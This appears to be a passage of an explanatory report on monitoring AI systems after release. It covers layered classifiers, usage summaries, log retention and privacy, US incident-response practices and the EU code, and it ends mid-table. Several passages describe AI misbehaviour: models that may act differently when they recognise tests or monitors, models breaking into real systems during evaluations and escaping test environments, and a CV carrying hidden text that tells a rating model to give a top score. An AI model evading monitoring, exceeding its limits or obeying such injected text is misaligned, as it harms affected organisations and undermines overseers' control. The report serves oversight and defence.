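# Monitoring released AI systems and learning from incidents: developer standards and government capacity

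## What monitoring after release covers, and who can see what

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring how an AI system behaves, how people use it and how it affects them once it is in operation. The system may be a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users or a model that sorts paperwork inside one company. AI companies already screen part of their own traffic for misuse, researchers and civil society organisations collect accounts of harm, and some governments, notably the European Union, have begun to require reports by law.

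After an AI system is released, someone has to detect that it has failed or is being misused, report this to people who can act, investigate the cause, estimate how often the same harm occurs elsewhere, and revise earlier beliefs about the system's risks. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm or broke a safety limit, though each law and database defines it differently. A *near miss* is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. *Exposure* is the number of uses, users or hours in which a given harm could have happened, and without it nobody can tell whether twenty incidents are many or few. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority about a particular event, from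 information sharing, the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments.

There are two competing approaches to monitoring released AI systems. In first-party monitoring, the companies that develop or provide the models monitor them under voluntary standards. In the other approach, governments build the legal authority, data access and staff to monitor AI systems directly. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, favour an active government role because companies have little incentive to publish what they find and outside researchers can rarely get access to company data. They also accept that a government has to know a good deal about the industry before it can ask for the right information.

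### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers now routinely test a model's abilities and risks before they release it. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) consider such tests valuable but inherently limited. Most take place in controlled settings, which lack the variety of real use.

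Even a long test can miss a rare failure by chance, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in every 100,000 requests on average. The probability that 10,000 test requests produce no such advice is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90%. If the released model handles ten million requests a day, it would give such advice about 100 times a day.

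Even that calculation overstates what the test can show, because it assumes that the test requests resemble what users will type. Often nobody knows what users will type, because a general-purpose model has no single intended use and its abilities depend on the prompt, the tools it can reach and the software around it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Some users also look for ways past the safeguards. In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that no fixed set of guardrails holds against every adaptive attack, and concluded that developers should keep monitoring and updating their systems instead of securing them once. Weaknesses will therefore remain, and only observation can establish how often people find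 them.

Some models can also tell when they are being tested. Rao and colleagues note that this has led to suspicion that such models act differently in ordinary use. If so, a good test result shows little about how a model behaves outside tests. Measuring live traffic helps because the situations are real, but it may not remove the problem, because a model that can recognise a test might also recognise a monitor. Several researchers whose work Rao and colleagues review warn of models that would cooperate only while the risk of detection is high.

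### What counts as monitoring

Rao and colleagues define the post-deployment period as starting when a system enters "at least partial working operation", and monitoring as any type of measurement from then on, continuous or not. They include only the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, and exclude social indicators, economic trends and the spread of AI through industry.

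It has become hard to say where monitoring after release should start, because models now act on the outside world while their developers are still testing them or using them in-house. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how its model Claude got into the real systems of three organisations during tests. The company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) adds cases on live websites, some run by US government agencies. A model used in-house is arguably already in partial operation. A model being tested is not, but an organisation whose server it enters suffers the same intrusion as it would from a model in operation.

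Three US agencies avoided this problem in October 2026 by ignoring the release date. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers "super intelligence" agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by taking actions on their own. NIST was still using the term "AI" in March. The document defines a *control incident* as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's limits, whether during development, evaluation or use. This boundary is more useful than the release date for learning from failures, even if it stretches the term "post-deployment".

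Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. The examples below all concern one imaginary tool, which a recruitment agency has built on a large language model to read job applications and rate them for its staff.

| Category | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Ratings shift after the developer updates the model |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | The tool stalls on Monday mornings, when most applications arrive |
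| Human factors | Whether people understand the system and get good results from it | Recruiters stop reading applications and accept every rating |
| Security | Whether the system withstands attack and misuse | An applicant hides text in a CV that tells the model to give a top rating |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and guidelines | The agency checks its ratings against discrimination law |
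| Large-scale impacts | Whether wide downstream effects are good for people | Hundreds of employers use the same model, so the same applicants fail everywhere |

The categories overlap, as their inventors admit. For example, the hidden text in the CV is a security failure, and it also stops the tool from rating applicants as intended.

NIST's AI centre drew the categories from three workshops in spring 2025 and from 87 papers. The papers focused more on security, while workshop participants talked more about human factors. Rao and colleagues think this could mean that too little research addresses how users and systems affect each other. That is plausible, but the workshop participants were an unusual sample. At the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 participants described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors. Their remarks show what concerned them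 but are poor evidence of where harm is most common. The lack of trusted standards in the field came up in both the workshops and the papers.

### Three kinds of data

The six categories describe what to look for. Stein and colleagues name three kinds of information needed to find it.

*Model integration and usage* information covers which businesses have built a model into their products and how heavily they use it. Typical figures are the volume of requests by industry or region and the minutes per month the model was unavailable. The companies that host models usually have these figures. *Application usage* information covers what people use a product for, whether it can browse the web or operate other tools, and, where users consent, anonymised logs of their chats. Whoever makes the application normally holds this information. *Impact and incident* information covers consequences. Some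 comes from company records, such as counts of refused requests and closed accounts, but much has to come from incident reports, surveys of affected people or employment statistics.

Any one of these supports only a weak conclusion. If a survey finds that applicants with certain names get fewer interviews, that alone does not show that AI was involved. Application data could show whether the employers had used AI to rate those applicants, and integration data could show whether they had all relied on the same model. With all three, an investigator can begin to separate a fault in one model from prejudice that existed before it. Stein and colleagues call this combination of sources "interconnected" monitoring. They compare it to how the US Food and Drug Administration monitors medicines. The agency links a drug's effects across the population to the observations of individual doctors, and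 can then add a warning to the label or take the drug off the market.

The third kind of data falls well outside the scope NIST set, which excludes social indicators such as employment rates. The recruitment agency can test its own tool for bias, but measuring one system cannot reveal that hundreds of employers are turning away the same people.

Each source also has distortions. Users who agree to share their chats may differ from those who refuse. Stein and colleagues point out that a company that has to publish how much misuse it catches gains a reason to catch less.

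### Who can see one request

Suppose a recruiter at the agency uploads the application of a bookkeeper who is returning to work after six years away. The tool adds the agency's standing instructions to the application and sends both to a model on a cloud company's servers. The model returns a low rating, and the bookkeeper gets a rejection letter.

The developer trained the model and knows the most about it, including its training data, test results and internal workings, but may know nothing about a particular request sent to it. Stein and colleagues give the example of Mistral Large, which the French company Mistral developed and Microsoft hosts on its Azure servers. In such an arrangement, requests go to the host, so the developer depends on others to learn how customers use its model and may hear only the complaints that a customer chooses to pass on.

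The cloud host receives and processes the text. It can measure how much its customers use the model, from which regions, and when the service fails. It may not be free to look at the content, because application makers and their users expect privacy, but it may process usage data anonymously for safety monitoring and commercial purposes. The host has no record of what happened to the bookkeeper.

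The recruitment agency is the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use. It has the instructions, the application, the rating and the recruiter's account, and only it knows for certain that the purpose is hiring. It cannot inspect the model or tell whether other customers have had the same fault. If the system is an agent that acts on the deployer's own network, the deployer is also best placed to notice anything odd, and CISA and partner agencies have advised organisations that adopt agents to monitor them continuously. Even an attentive deployer will miss some use. Participants in NIST's workshops described employees who have an authorised AI tool but still take certain questions to a personal account.

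The recruiter, as the user, sees each application with its rating and could spot an absurd result. But recruiters look at single cases, and a slight bias against career breaks would not show in any one of them. Asking users for feedback helps less than one might hope. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

The bookkeeper is a bystander, someone affected by a system she never used. She knows she was qualified, which is the fact most relevant to whether harm occurred, but she may not know that a model was involved, so she is unlikely to report an AI incident. If the harm is slightly worse odds for thousands of applicants, it may not be detectable in any one applicant's case.

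Developers tend to know more about what caused an incident, and bystanders more about the harm it did. Sharing this information is difficult because activity logs contain personal data that a company may not lawfully share without consent, contracts promise confidentiality to business customers, and much of the rest is a trade secret.

Some companies, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT, develop the models, host them and run the application, so they can have the request, the response and the user's account in one place. Even then, they see only what happens in the conversation. Clio, a tool Anthropic built to study how people use its models, cannot determine with certainty what a user intended, and chat data do not show the full effects on society.

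Users can run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, without involving the developer or a cloud host. If the agency ran such a model on rented servers, the host would still have usage data, but if it used its own machines, no outside company would have any record of the request. A participant in the NIST workshops called these models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

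The request does not pass through the government, so to learn about the bookkeeper's case, or the thousands like it, a government has to ask for information, compel its disclosure or gather it itself, as the US Census Bureau does when it surveys businesses about their use of AI. It is also not settled which of the companies on the request's path should do the monitoring. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 people in May, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying.

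## How developers detect problems in models they have released

Developers that serve their own models already check traffic in layers. Automated checks that use little compute cover every request, and slower ones that use more compute cover the small share that looks suspicious. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, describe the usual sequence: classifiers screen prompts and responses while the model is answering, heavier classifiers check the flagged interactions afterwards, and further monitors periodically review accumulated logs. Developers also summarise how people use their models and receive reports from users, researchers and their own staff.

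### Fast classifiers on prompts and responses

A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, in this case harmful and harmless. It takes the user's prompt and the model's response and outputs a score. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the response or sends the exchange for closer inspection. The check has to be fast because the user is waiting for an answer, and it has to use little compute because it runs on all traffic.

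*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to keep its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system checks the prompt, then checks the response in small batches as the model produces it. It always assesses the response together with the prompt, because some responses look harmless on their own. All traffic first goes through a *linear probe*, a simple formula that estimates the probability of harm from numbers the model already computes internally as it writes, so the probe adds almost no computation. About 5.5% of traffic then goes to a stronger check, which combines the probe with a separate language model trained for the task. In a trial run alongside real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of it, compared with the 0.38% that an earlier version had refused.

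At a rate of 0.05%, a system handling ten million exchanges a day would still refuse 5,000 of them. That rate includes both correct and mistaken flags, so it does not show how many users the system would refuse unfairly.

Google has developed a similar design. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a probe that passes a case to a more expensive language model only when the probe's score falls between two thresholds. Moving the thresholds apart sends more cases to the language model and raises the cost.

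A classifier finds only the kinds of harm its developers trained it to find, so one built to detect weapons-related harm will not detect fraud. It also judges one conversation at a time. Real conversations contain grey areas that artificial training examples lack. Once in use, Anthropic's classifier for nuclear weapons questions caught the company's own testers, who did not know it was running, but it also flagged harmless discussions of current events.

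### Slower review of flagged sessions

A slower automated review can use a larger model and read more context. It examines the flagged conversation, often together with similar ones, and assesses whether the case is real and how serious it is. Staff then review the remaining cases. Anthropic found that reviewing several conversations flagged by the nuclear classifier together was enough to recognise the current events discussions as harmless.

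In hierarchical summarisation, a model summarises each interaction, and the summaries are then examined as a group. Anthropic developed the method to monitor models that operate a computer for the user, because many actions that look innocent individually can add up to harm. For example, a user who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers.

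A slower review is needed mainly because harmful conversations are rare, so most of the fast classifier's alerts are false. Suppose a developer handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. If the fast classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it produces 90 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. If the slower review then keeps 95% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, about 86 true alerts and 100 false ones remain.

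| | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the fast classifier | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Left after the slower review | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

The numbers are invented, but whenever harm is rare, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms because it checks so many harmless conversations. If a human reviewer needs ten minutes per alert, reviewing every alert from the fast classifier would take about 210 people working eight hours a day. If the slower review filtered those alerts first, four people would be enough. Sidhu and colleagues expect this burden to get harder to manage as AI systems and their monitors grow.

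Multiplying the rates assumes that the two stages make independent errors, so that the slower review is as accurate on conversations the classifier has flagged as on any others. In practice, both may wrongly flag the same harmless material, such as a novelist's research or a security lecturer's exercises. If the slower review kept 10% of the false alerts instead of 1%, about 1,000 would remain, and only 8% of the final alerts would be real.

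The slower review also cannot catch the ten harmful conversations that the fast classifier missed, and the developer does not know how many it missed. Staff could estimate the number by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations, but at these rates they would have to read about a million to expect to find one that was harmful.

### Analysis of stored logs

Some misuse looks harmless when each conversation is viewed alone. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples of campaigns that are detected only when classifiers examine many requests together. Use of a business customer's stolen login is another case, since each request may look like normal work and only the change in the account's behaviour is unusual.

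This layer analyzes prompts and responses stored over days or weeks, along with the account and time for each. It identifies links between sessions and accounts, which investigators follow up and which may lead to a ban.

Developers analyze logs after the fact, when the harm may already have happened, and they can examine only the records they kept. For its most capable models, for instance, Anthropic deletes unflagged business conversations after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. If a complaint arrives after two months, there may be nothing left to examine. Agents' logs are harder to analyze because their work can run through several companies' systems, each with part of the record. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure as an unsolved problem in monitoring.

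### Summaries of use: Clio and its successor

Classifiers look for harms that somebody has already thought of, so Anthropic built Clio to help find the others. Clio turns a large sample of conversations into a map of what people were using the model for, without showing analysts the conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024).

A language model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details. Software then converts each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and a standard algorithm groups answers with similar embeddings into clusters. Another model writes a title and a short summary for each cluster, again without private details. Clio discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a final model removes any summaries that still contain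 private information.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they knew. Clio identified the right category for 94% of them, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so ten million would cost about $4,900 at that rate.

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. In one case, Clio showed many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were automated and coordinated, and Anthropic removed them. The company also ran Clio after it released a model that could operate a computer, and before the 2024 US elections, when it did not know what misuse to expect.

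Clio can also expose mistakes in the classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning a random sample of conversations was, then compared each cluster's average rating with how often the classifiers had flagged conversations in it. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. In some cases where they disagreed, the classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs, programmers asking about network security, and Dungeons & Dragons players listing their monsters' combat statistics. The classifiers had also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. But the comparison treats the model's ratings as correct, so it cannot reveal mistakes that the model and the classifiers share.

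Clio finds patterns across many conversations, so it is useless for detecting an isolated case of extreme misuse. Worrying behaviour may also have occurred even when Clio shows no worrying cluster. For these reasons, Anthropic treats Clio's results as leads and does not ban anyone based on a cluster alone.

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups use the tool, by then renamed Anthropic Insights, to research their own questions. The groups came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and each received results from about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that the results depend heavily on how researchers word a question, and that errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. The groups could practise on a public collection of chats, but some questions that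 worked there produced misleading categories when applied to conversations with Claude.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a bias towards overstating problems. A model asked to name a problem in every conversation will name one, however trivial. The instructions for writing cluster summaries also favour clear descriptions of harm, so the summaries sometimes overstate it. A developer that counted such clusters would overestimate how often its model causes trouble, although one might expect a company's own figures to underestimate it.

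### Reports from users, researchers and staff

People can notice failures that no automated monitor is designed to detect. Their complaints and tips are leads that someone at the company has to check. Anthropic says it learns of misuse from its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources, as well as from its detection tools. In 2025 it described paying outside researchers for reports of serious weaknesses in its safeguards, and hiring contractors to watch public forums and black markets for stolen logins.

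The best evidence on how much human reports contribute comes from Microsoft. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used the company's incident database from June 2020 to February 2024 to compare hundreds of thousands of incidents involving generative AI with the same number from other cloud services. It identified the generative AI incidents by the name of the service or by words such as "GPT" in the incident's title.

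| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents reported by automated monitors | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |

Many of the monitors were adapted from tools for ordinary cloud services, which measure problems like failed requests and slow responses. These tools don't detect when a model responds quickly but with nonsense, so users often reported that kind of failure. Nearly half of the AI services were also still in development or preview, so automated detection may improve as they mature. Engineers took about 1.7 times as long to deal with an AI incident as with other incidents, partly because reports from people usually lack the diagnostic information that monitors attach.

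Sidhu and colleagues cite the 38.3% as evidence of systemic gaps in automated detection. The figure is evidence of gaps in detecting service breakdowns, but it provides little evidence about misuse or injury. In the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues examined in detail, the main symptom was poor performance in about half and a failure to deploy in over a third. Only 14.5% involved bad output. The data come from one company and end in early 2024. They also cover only incidents that people or monitors noticed, so they don't show that monitors catch 61.7% of all failures.

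Reports also miss problems that people don't notice or don't care enough to mention. Users who misuse a model are especially unlikely to complain, because they got what they wanted.

### What the layers miss together

Automated monitoring requires traffic that the developer can read, so it doesn't cover open-weight models running on other people's machines. The developer can learn of problems with those models only from outside reports.

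Developers can only partly monitor how their models are used by business customers whose agreements prevent the developer from keeping their data. A fast classifier can still check each request as it passes through, but there is no log to analyse afterwards. Anthropic also excludes these customers when it runs Clio, even for safety investigations. Many of the companies that want these terms work in banking, health care or law, where a fault can be expensive.

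Monitoring also misses diffuse harms, because the individual outputs look harmless. When the recruitment tool gives the returning bookkeeper a low rating, the text is polite and plausible and contains nothing for a classifier to flag. A summary of use might show that many people rate job applications with the model, but not that the ratings are unfair. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that detecting such harms depends entirely on reports from the people affected, who, like the bookkeeper, may not know that a model was involved.

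Other harm happens after the conversation ends. The Stanford group that used Anthropic's data found that over half of the Claude conversations it studied involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Suppose a user asks for the deadline to appeal against a tax bill, and the model gives a date two weeks after the real one. The log contains a clear question, a confident answer and a thank-you. The user learns of the mistake when the tax office rejects the appeal, and may never tell the developer. Better classifiers would not help much here, because the evidence of harm is outside the log.

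### The conflict between logging and privacy

Developers could close some of these gaps by keeping more data for longer, but chats can contain sensitive information, such as details of people's illnesses or companies' unpublished accounts. Summaries such as Clio's are a compromise that lets developers learn about patterns across chats without anyone reading them. How well this protects people's privacy is disputed.

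Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks and the data it planned to publish from the 2026 studies. The researchers could not identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) considered a more active attacker, who already knows a few facts about the target and can influence the data that go into Clio. Using a local copy of Clio and artificial medical chats, they recovered the target's illness in up to 65% of cases when Clio processed about a thousand chats. With 100,000 chats and Claude models, the figure fell to 2%.

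Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. The drop to 2% supports the company's view that scale protects most users. But in those 2% of cases the attacker could be confident the answer was right, which is still serious for the person concerned. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that any combination of informal protections will suffice and point to URANIA, a system with mathematical guarantees of privacy. Tamkin and colleagues had considered such guarantees and found them difficult to apply to free-text summaries.

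Investigators need logs rather than summaries to follow one attacker through many sessions. Before 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both offered certain business customers *zero data retention*, which means the developer does not keep prompts and responses after processing a request. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic no longer offered this for its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and required 30 days of storage. By default, no employee could read the stored text, but a small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation if, for example, an automated system had flagged it. A tamper-proof log recorded each access.

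Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found these terms hard to accept, and in August OpenAI previewed an alternative. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its existing checks for zero-retention customers judge each interaction separately, while some serious risks may become apparent only across several. Its new system, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related interactions without letting staff see the content. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* notes that, as an exception, OpenAI may keep images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review and reporting.

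A narrow signal protects privacy because it carries little information, but this also limits its usefulness. Someone has to decide in advance which patterns should trigger a signal, so the system is poorly suited to finding harms that nobody expected. If OpenAI's staff cannot read the conversations behind a signal, they will also have trouble telling false alarms from real ones.

Anthropic responded in September with *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which describes a system in which customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen logins or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. It sends any flags directly to the customer, whose staff review them. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise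 Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system entered public beta in November. Until it was ready, Anthropic again gave eligible customers zero retention on the Fable models, and so went without the stored data that it says effective detection requires.

The arrangement suits a bank that fears a thief has stolen an employee's login, because the bank wants to catch the thief and knows what its employees normally do. It works less well if the customer's management approves of the misuse, since the flag then goes to the people responsible. A campaign across several customers may also be harder to piece together when each holds its own logs and reviews its own flags. Anthropic loses a source of corrections for its classifiers unless customers tell it which flags were wrong. Outsiders who later need the records, including governments, will have to ask the customer for them.

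## What voluntary monitoring standards ask of developers

Anthropic changed its data retention terms twice during 2026, and neither the company nor its customers had a generally accepted standard for judging which arrangement was adequate. Public bodies in the United States and Europe have started to write monitoring standards, which so far are voluntary for developers.

### The gaps NIST found

Rao and colleagues asked practitioners what stood in the way of good monitoring, and many said they had nothing to measure their own efforts against. Participants often did not know what to monitor, or what to do when a monitor found something odd. One asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. Another said that each use of AI has its own way of calculating performance, which makes it hard to build one tool for all of them. Some useful methods may already exist in other fields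 under different names.

Companies also have few ways to learn from each other's failures. Participants were unsure where to report strange behaviour by a model, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Rao and colleagues review literature that identifies the lack of a central body to receive such reports. Public incident databases partly fill the gap, but participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage.

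Competition and cost make both problems worse. Customers may not pay extra for monitoring, and a company that shares what it finds may invite lawsuits. Monitoring also takes computing power and qualified staff, especially when agents work on long tasks. One participant warned that an organisation with too few experts could have blind spots and be overconfident. Others blamed bureaucracy, describing studies that waited months for approval even though they were exempt from full ethical review.

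A published standard could give developers common methods and a common reporting format, but it would not make monitoring cheaper or reward companies for doing more of it.

### Ten practices from three US agencies

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies published it in October, after models from several companies broke out of test environments and into real systems that summer. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments.

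The agencies use "super intelligence", or SI, for what most people would call "advanced AI", and their definition of an SI agent sets no minimum level of intelligence. In May, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, still used the term "AI incident".

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers, and the NSA (2026) urged all organisations that use such systems to adopt them. In April, the NSA (2026), Australia's cyber security centre and other partners announced separate guidance for deployers. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* advises them to limit what agents can access, model likely threats and assess security regularly.

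The October practices cover only control incidents, in which an agent breaches its operator's limits without instruction from anyone. They leave out much of what a developer monitors in a released chatbot, such as users asking for help with fraud. They also leave out cases where an agent follows instructions that a job applicant hid in a CV, because the agencies treat actions prompted by an attacker as instructed.

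Suppose a developer leaves an agent running overnight to look for weaknesses in practice software. The agent is allowed to contact only the test's computers.

Before a test, the developer gives the agent access only to what the task needs and tells it in writing what it may and may not do. The test runs on machines that the developer discards afterwards. All network traffic goes through a gateway that staff can monitor and that, where possible, allows connections only to approved addresses. Staff look for ways the agent could copy the model's weights, leave something running or communicate unobserved. The agencies tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up, so the developer also needs a quick way to stop the agent.

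The developer also decides in advance what counts as an incident or a near miss and how to score its severity. It rehearses its response, works with outside auditors, and gives owners of affected systems a way to contact it. Otherwise, an outsider who notices an intrusion before the developer does may have nobody to report it to.

**Detect.** Developers should monitor for unexpected activity, and validate and secure the monitors. In the example, the gateway raises an alert when the agent tries an address that is not on the list. Before the test, staff could try a forbidden connection to check that the alert works, and store the gateway's records where the agent cannot change them. Johnson says teams should consider every layer, from the model and its surrounding software to the host computer and the network, because each can have controls that stop or reveal a breach.

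Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that leading companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in tests, because of the volume of data. Johnson reads the guidance as a warning against relying on AI alone, but the sentence quoted in support is about testing controls before use, which the agencies want both humans and AI systems to do. Scarce human attention is probably better used there, since people can test a control thoroughly but cannot watch every action an agent takes.

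In the response step, the developer collects, keeps and analyses evidence, and shuts down the unwanted activity. Although the numbering puts evidence first, the practical solution is to save the records automatically and block the agent at once, so that it does not keep attacking someone else's server while staff study the logs. Johnson writes that the agencies want companies to have shutdown policies for when to take a model or a test offline. With such a policy, an engineer on duty overnight does not have to decide alone whether to stop an expensive run.

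**Recover.** Before restarting the agent, the developer checks and strengthens its containment. If the agent got out through a badly configured server, staff would close that route, try it again themselves and look for similar ones. The guidance also calls for executives to help decide whether to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks. This means the decision isn't left solely to a team that may be behind schedule, although executives also have commercial reasons to restart.

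**Report.** The developer coordinates with affected parties, notifies the government and shares information publicly. If the agent entered someone's server, the owner needs to know quickly so they can look for damage and change passwords. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism has some merit, because voluntary practices give the server's owner no right to see the developer's logs or even to receive a warning.

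### NIST's planned revision of its incident guide

The October practices draw on NIST's general guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents, Special Publication 800-61. NIST (2025) published the guide's third revision in April 2025 and now plans another because of AI. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told NIST to help bring AI into the standards and methods that incident response teams use.

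The existing guide deals mainly with events that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, or that break laws or security policies. A model that gives a taxpayer the wrong deadline may do none of these things. At the May workshop, Raunak and Cihon therefore proposed two lines of work. One would update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI systems, such as model theft or training data poisoning. The other would produce recommendations for misuse and malfunction, including false answers and chatbots that encourage delusions or self-harm.

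They also suggested that the work on misuse and malfunction might focus on national security and public safety. This would make the task manageable, but the guidance would offer little to the bookkeeper rejected by a recruitment tool.

On 2 November NIST announced Internal Report 8621, its report on the workshop. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. As future work, NIST lists the revision of the guide, new resources for model developers, monitoring and evidence collection, and the sharing of incident information. Developers cannot yet measure themselves against these plans.

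### The European code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but the duties it covers are legally binding. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to society. A company can follow the Code to show that it meets these duties. A company that does not sign must still show compliance in some other way.

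Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, signatories agree to gather information after release about what their models can do, how they tend to behave and what effects they have. Signatories use this information to judge whether the risks are still acceptable and whether to update the model report they give to the EU's AI Office. If a signatory builds its own products on a model, it has to monitor the model in those products too.

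The measure lists methods such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, payments for people who find flaws, monitoring of public forums, and log analysis that protects privacy. Signatories also agree to give independent evaluators free access to their models.

The Code and the October practices mostly address different risks, and neither gives developers a complete standard for monitoring. Measure 3.5 concerns a model's risks once people are using it, while the US agencies are mainly concerned with an agent that breaks out while its developer is training or testing it. A developer could contain its agents perfectly in tests and still have little idea of how its released chatbot affects people.

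### What developers say they do

Sidhu and colleagues read the public safety and security frameworks of eleven AI developers to see what each had committed to. They recorded whether a framework mentioned a practice explicitly, vaguely or not at all. Their results give these totals:

| Practice | Explicit | Vague | No mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels for reporting problems | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Payments for finding flaws (bug bounties) | 8 | 2 | 1 |
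| Monitoring of users | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Monitoring of outputs | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Ways for staff to raise concerns | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Incident response | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Adversarial testing (red teaming) | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Tracing outputs back to the model | 2 | 0 | 9 |

The frameworks differ widely. Microsoft's explicitly includes six of the eight practices, while Meta's, which concentrates on assessing risks before release, explicitly includes none. OpenAI's mentions a plan for monitoring and incident response but doesn't describe how the plan works. In Sidhu and colleagues' summaries of the eleven frameworks, no developer commits to a detection time, a period for keeping logs or a maximum rate of missed incidents.

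These totals roughly reflect what companies have published, but they are a poor guide to what companies do. Anthropic is counted as not mentioning user monitoring, although it investigates and bans accounts. Some of the scoring is also debatable. Magic and NVIDIA get credit for bug bounties, but the summaries of their policies mention only ways to report a flaw, not payment. The summary for xAI does mention bounties, yet the table marks its commitment as vague.

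Sidhu and colleagues propose twenty guidelines to make monitoring more consistent. Developers would set a target for the average time between the start of an incident and its detection, with stricter targets for riskier systems. Missing the target would trigger a further step, such as an outside audit. Developers would also write down how many false alarms and missed incidents they will tolerate, and recalibrate their monitors regularly and after every major change to the model.

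The guidelines also call for logs that identify the model version, reveal any later tampering, and include evidence of how many people an incident affected and for how long. They allow staff to silence repetitive alerts, except in the most serious categories. They also tell developers to collect as little personal data as they can, even though this conflicts with detailed logging.

### What would make a standard checkable

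A developer can truthfully claim to follow many of these recommendations while doing very little. To tell whether it really follows a standard, an outsider needs to know which signals and how much of its traffic it monitors, how quickly it detects incidents, how many it misses and how long it keeps logs. The figures below are invented to show the difference in wording.

| | Hard to check | Checkable |
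|---|---|---|
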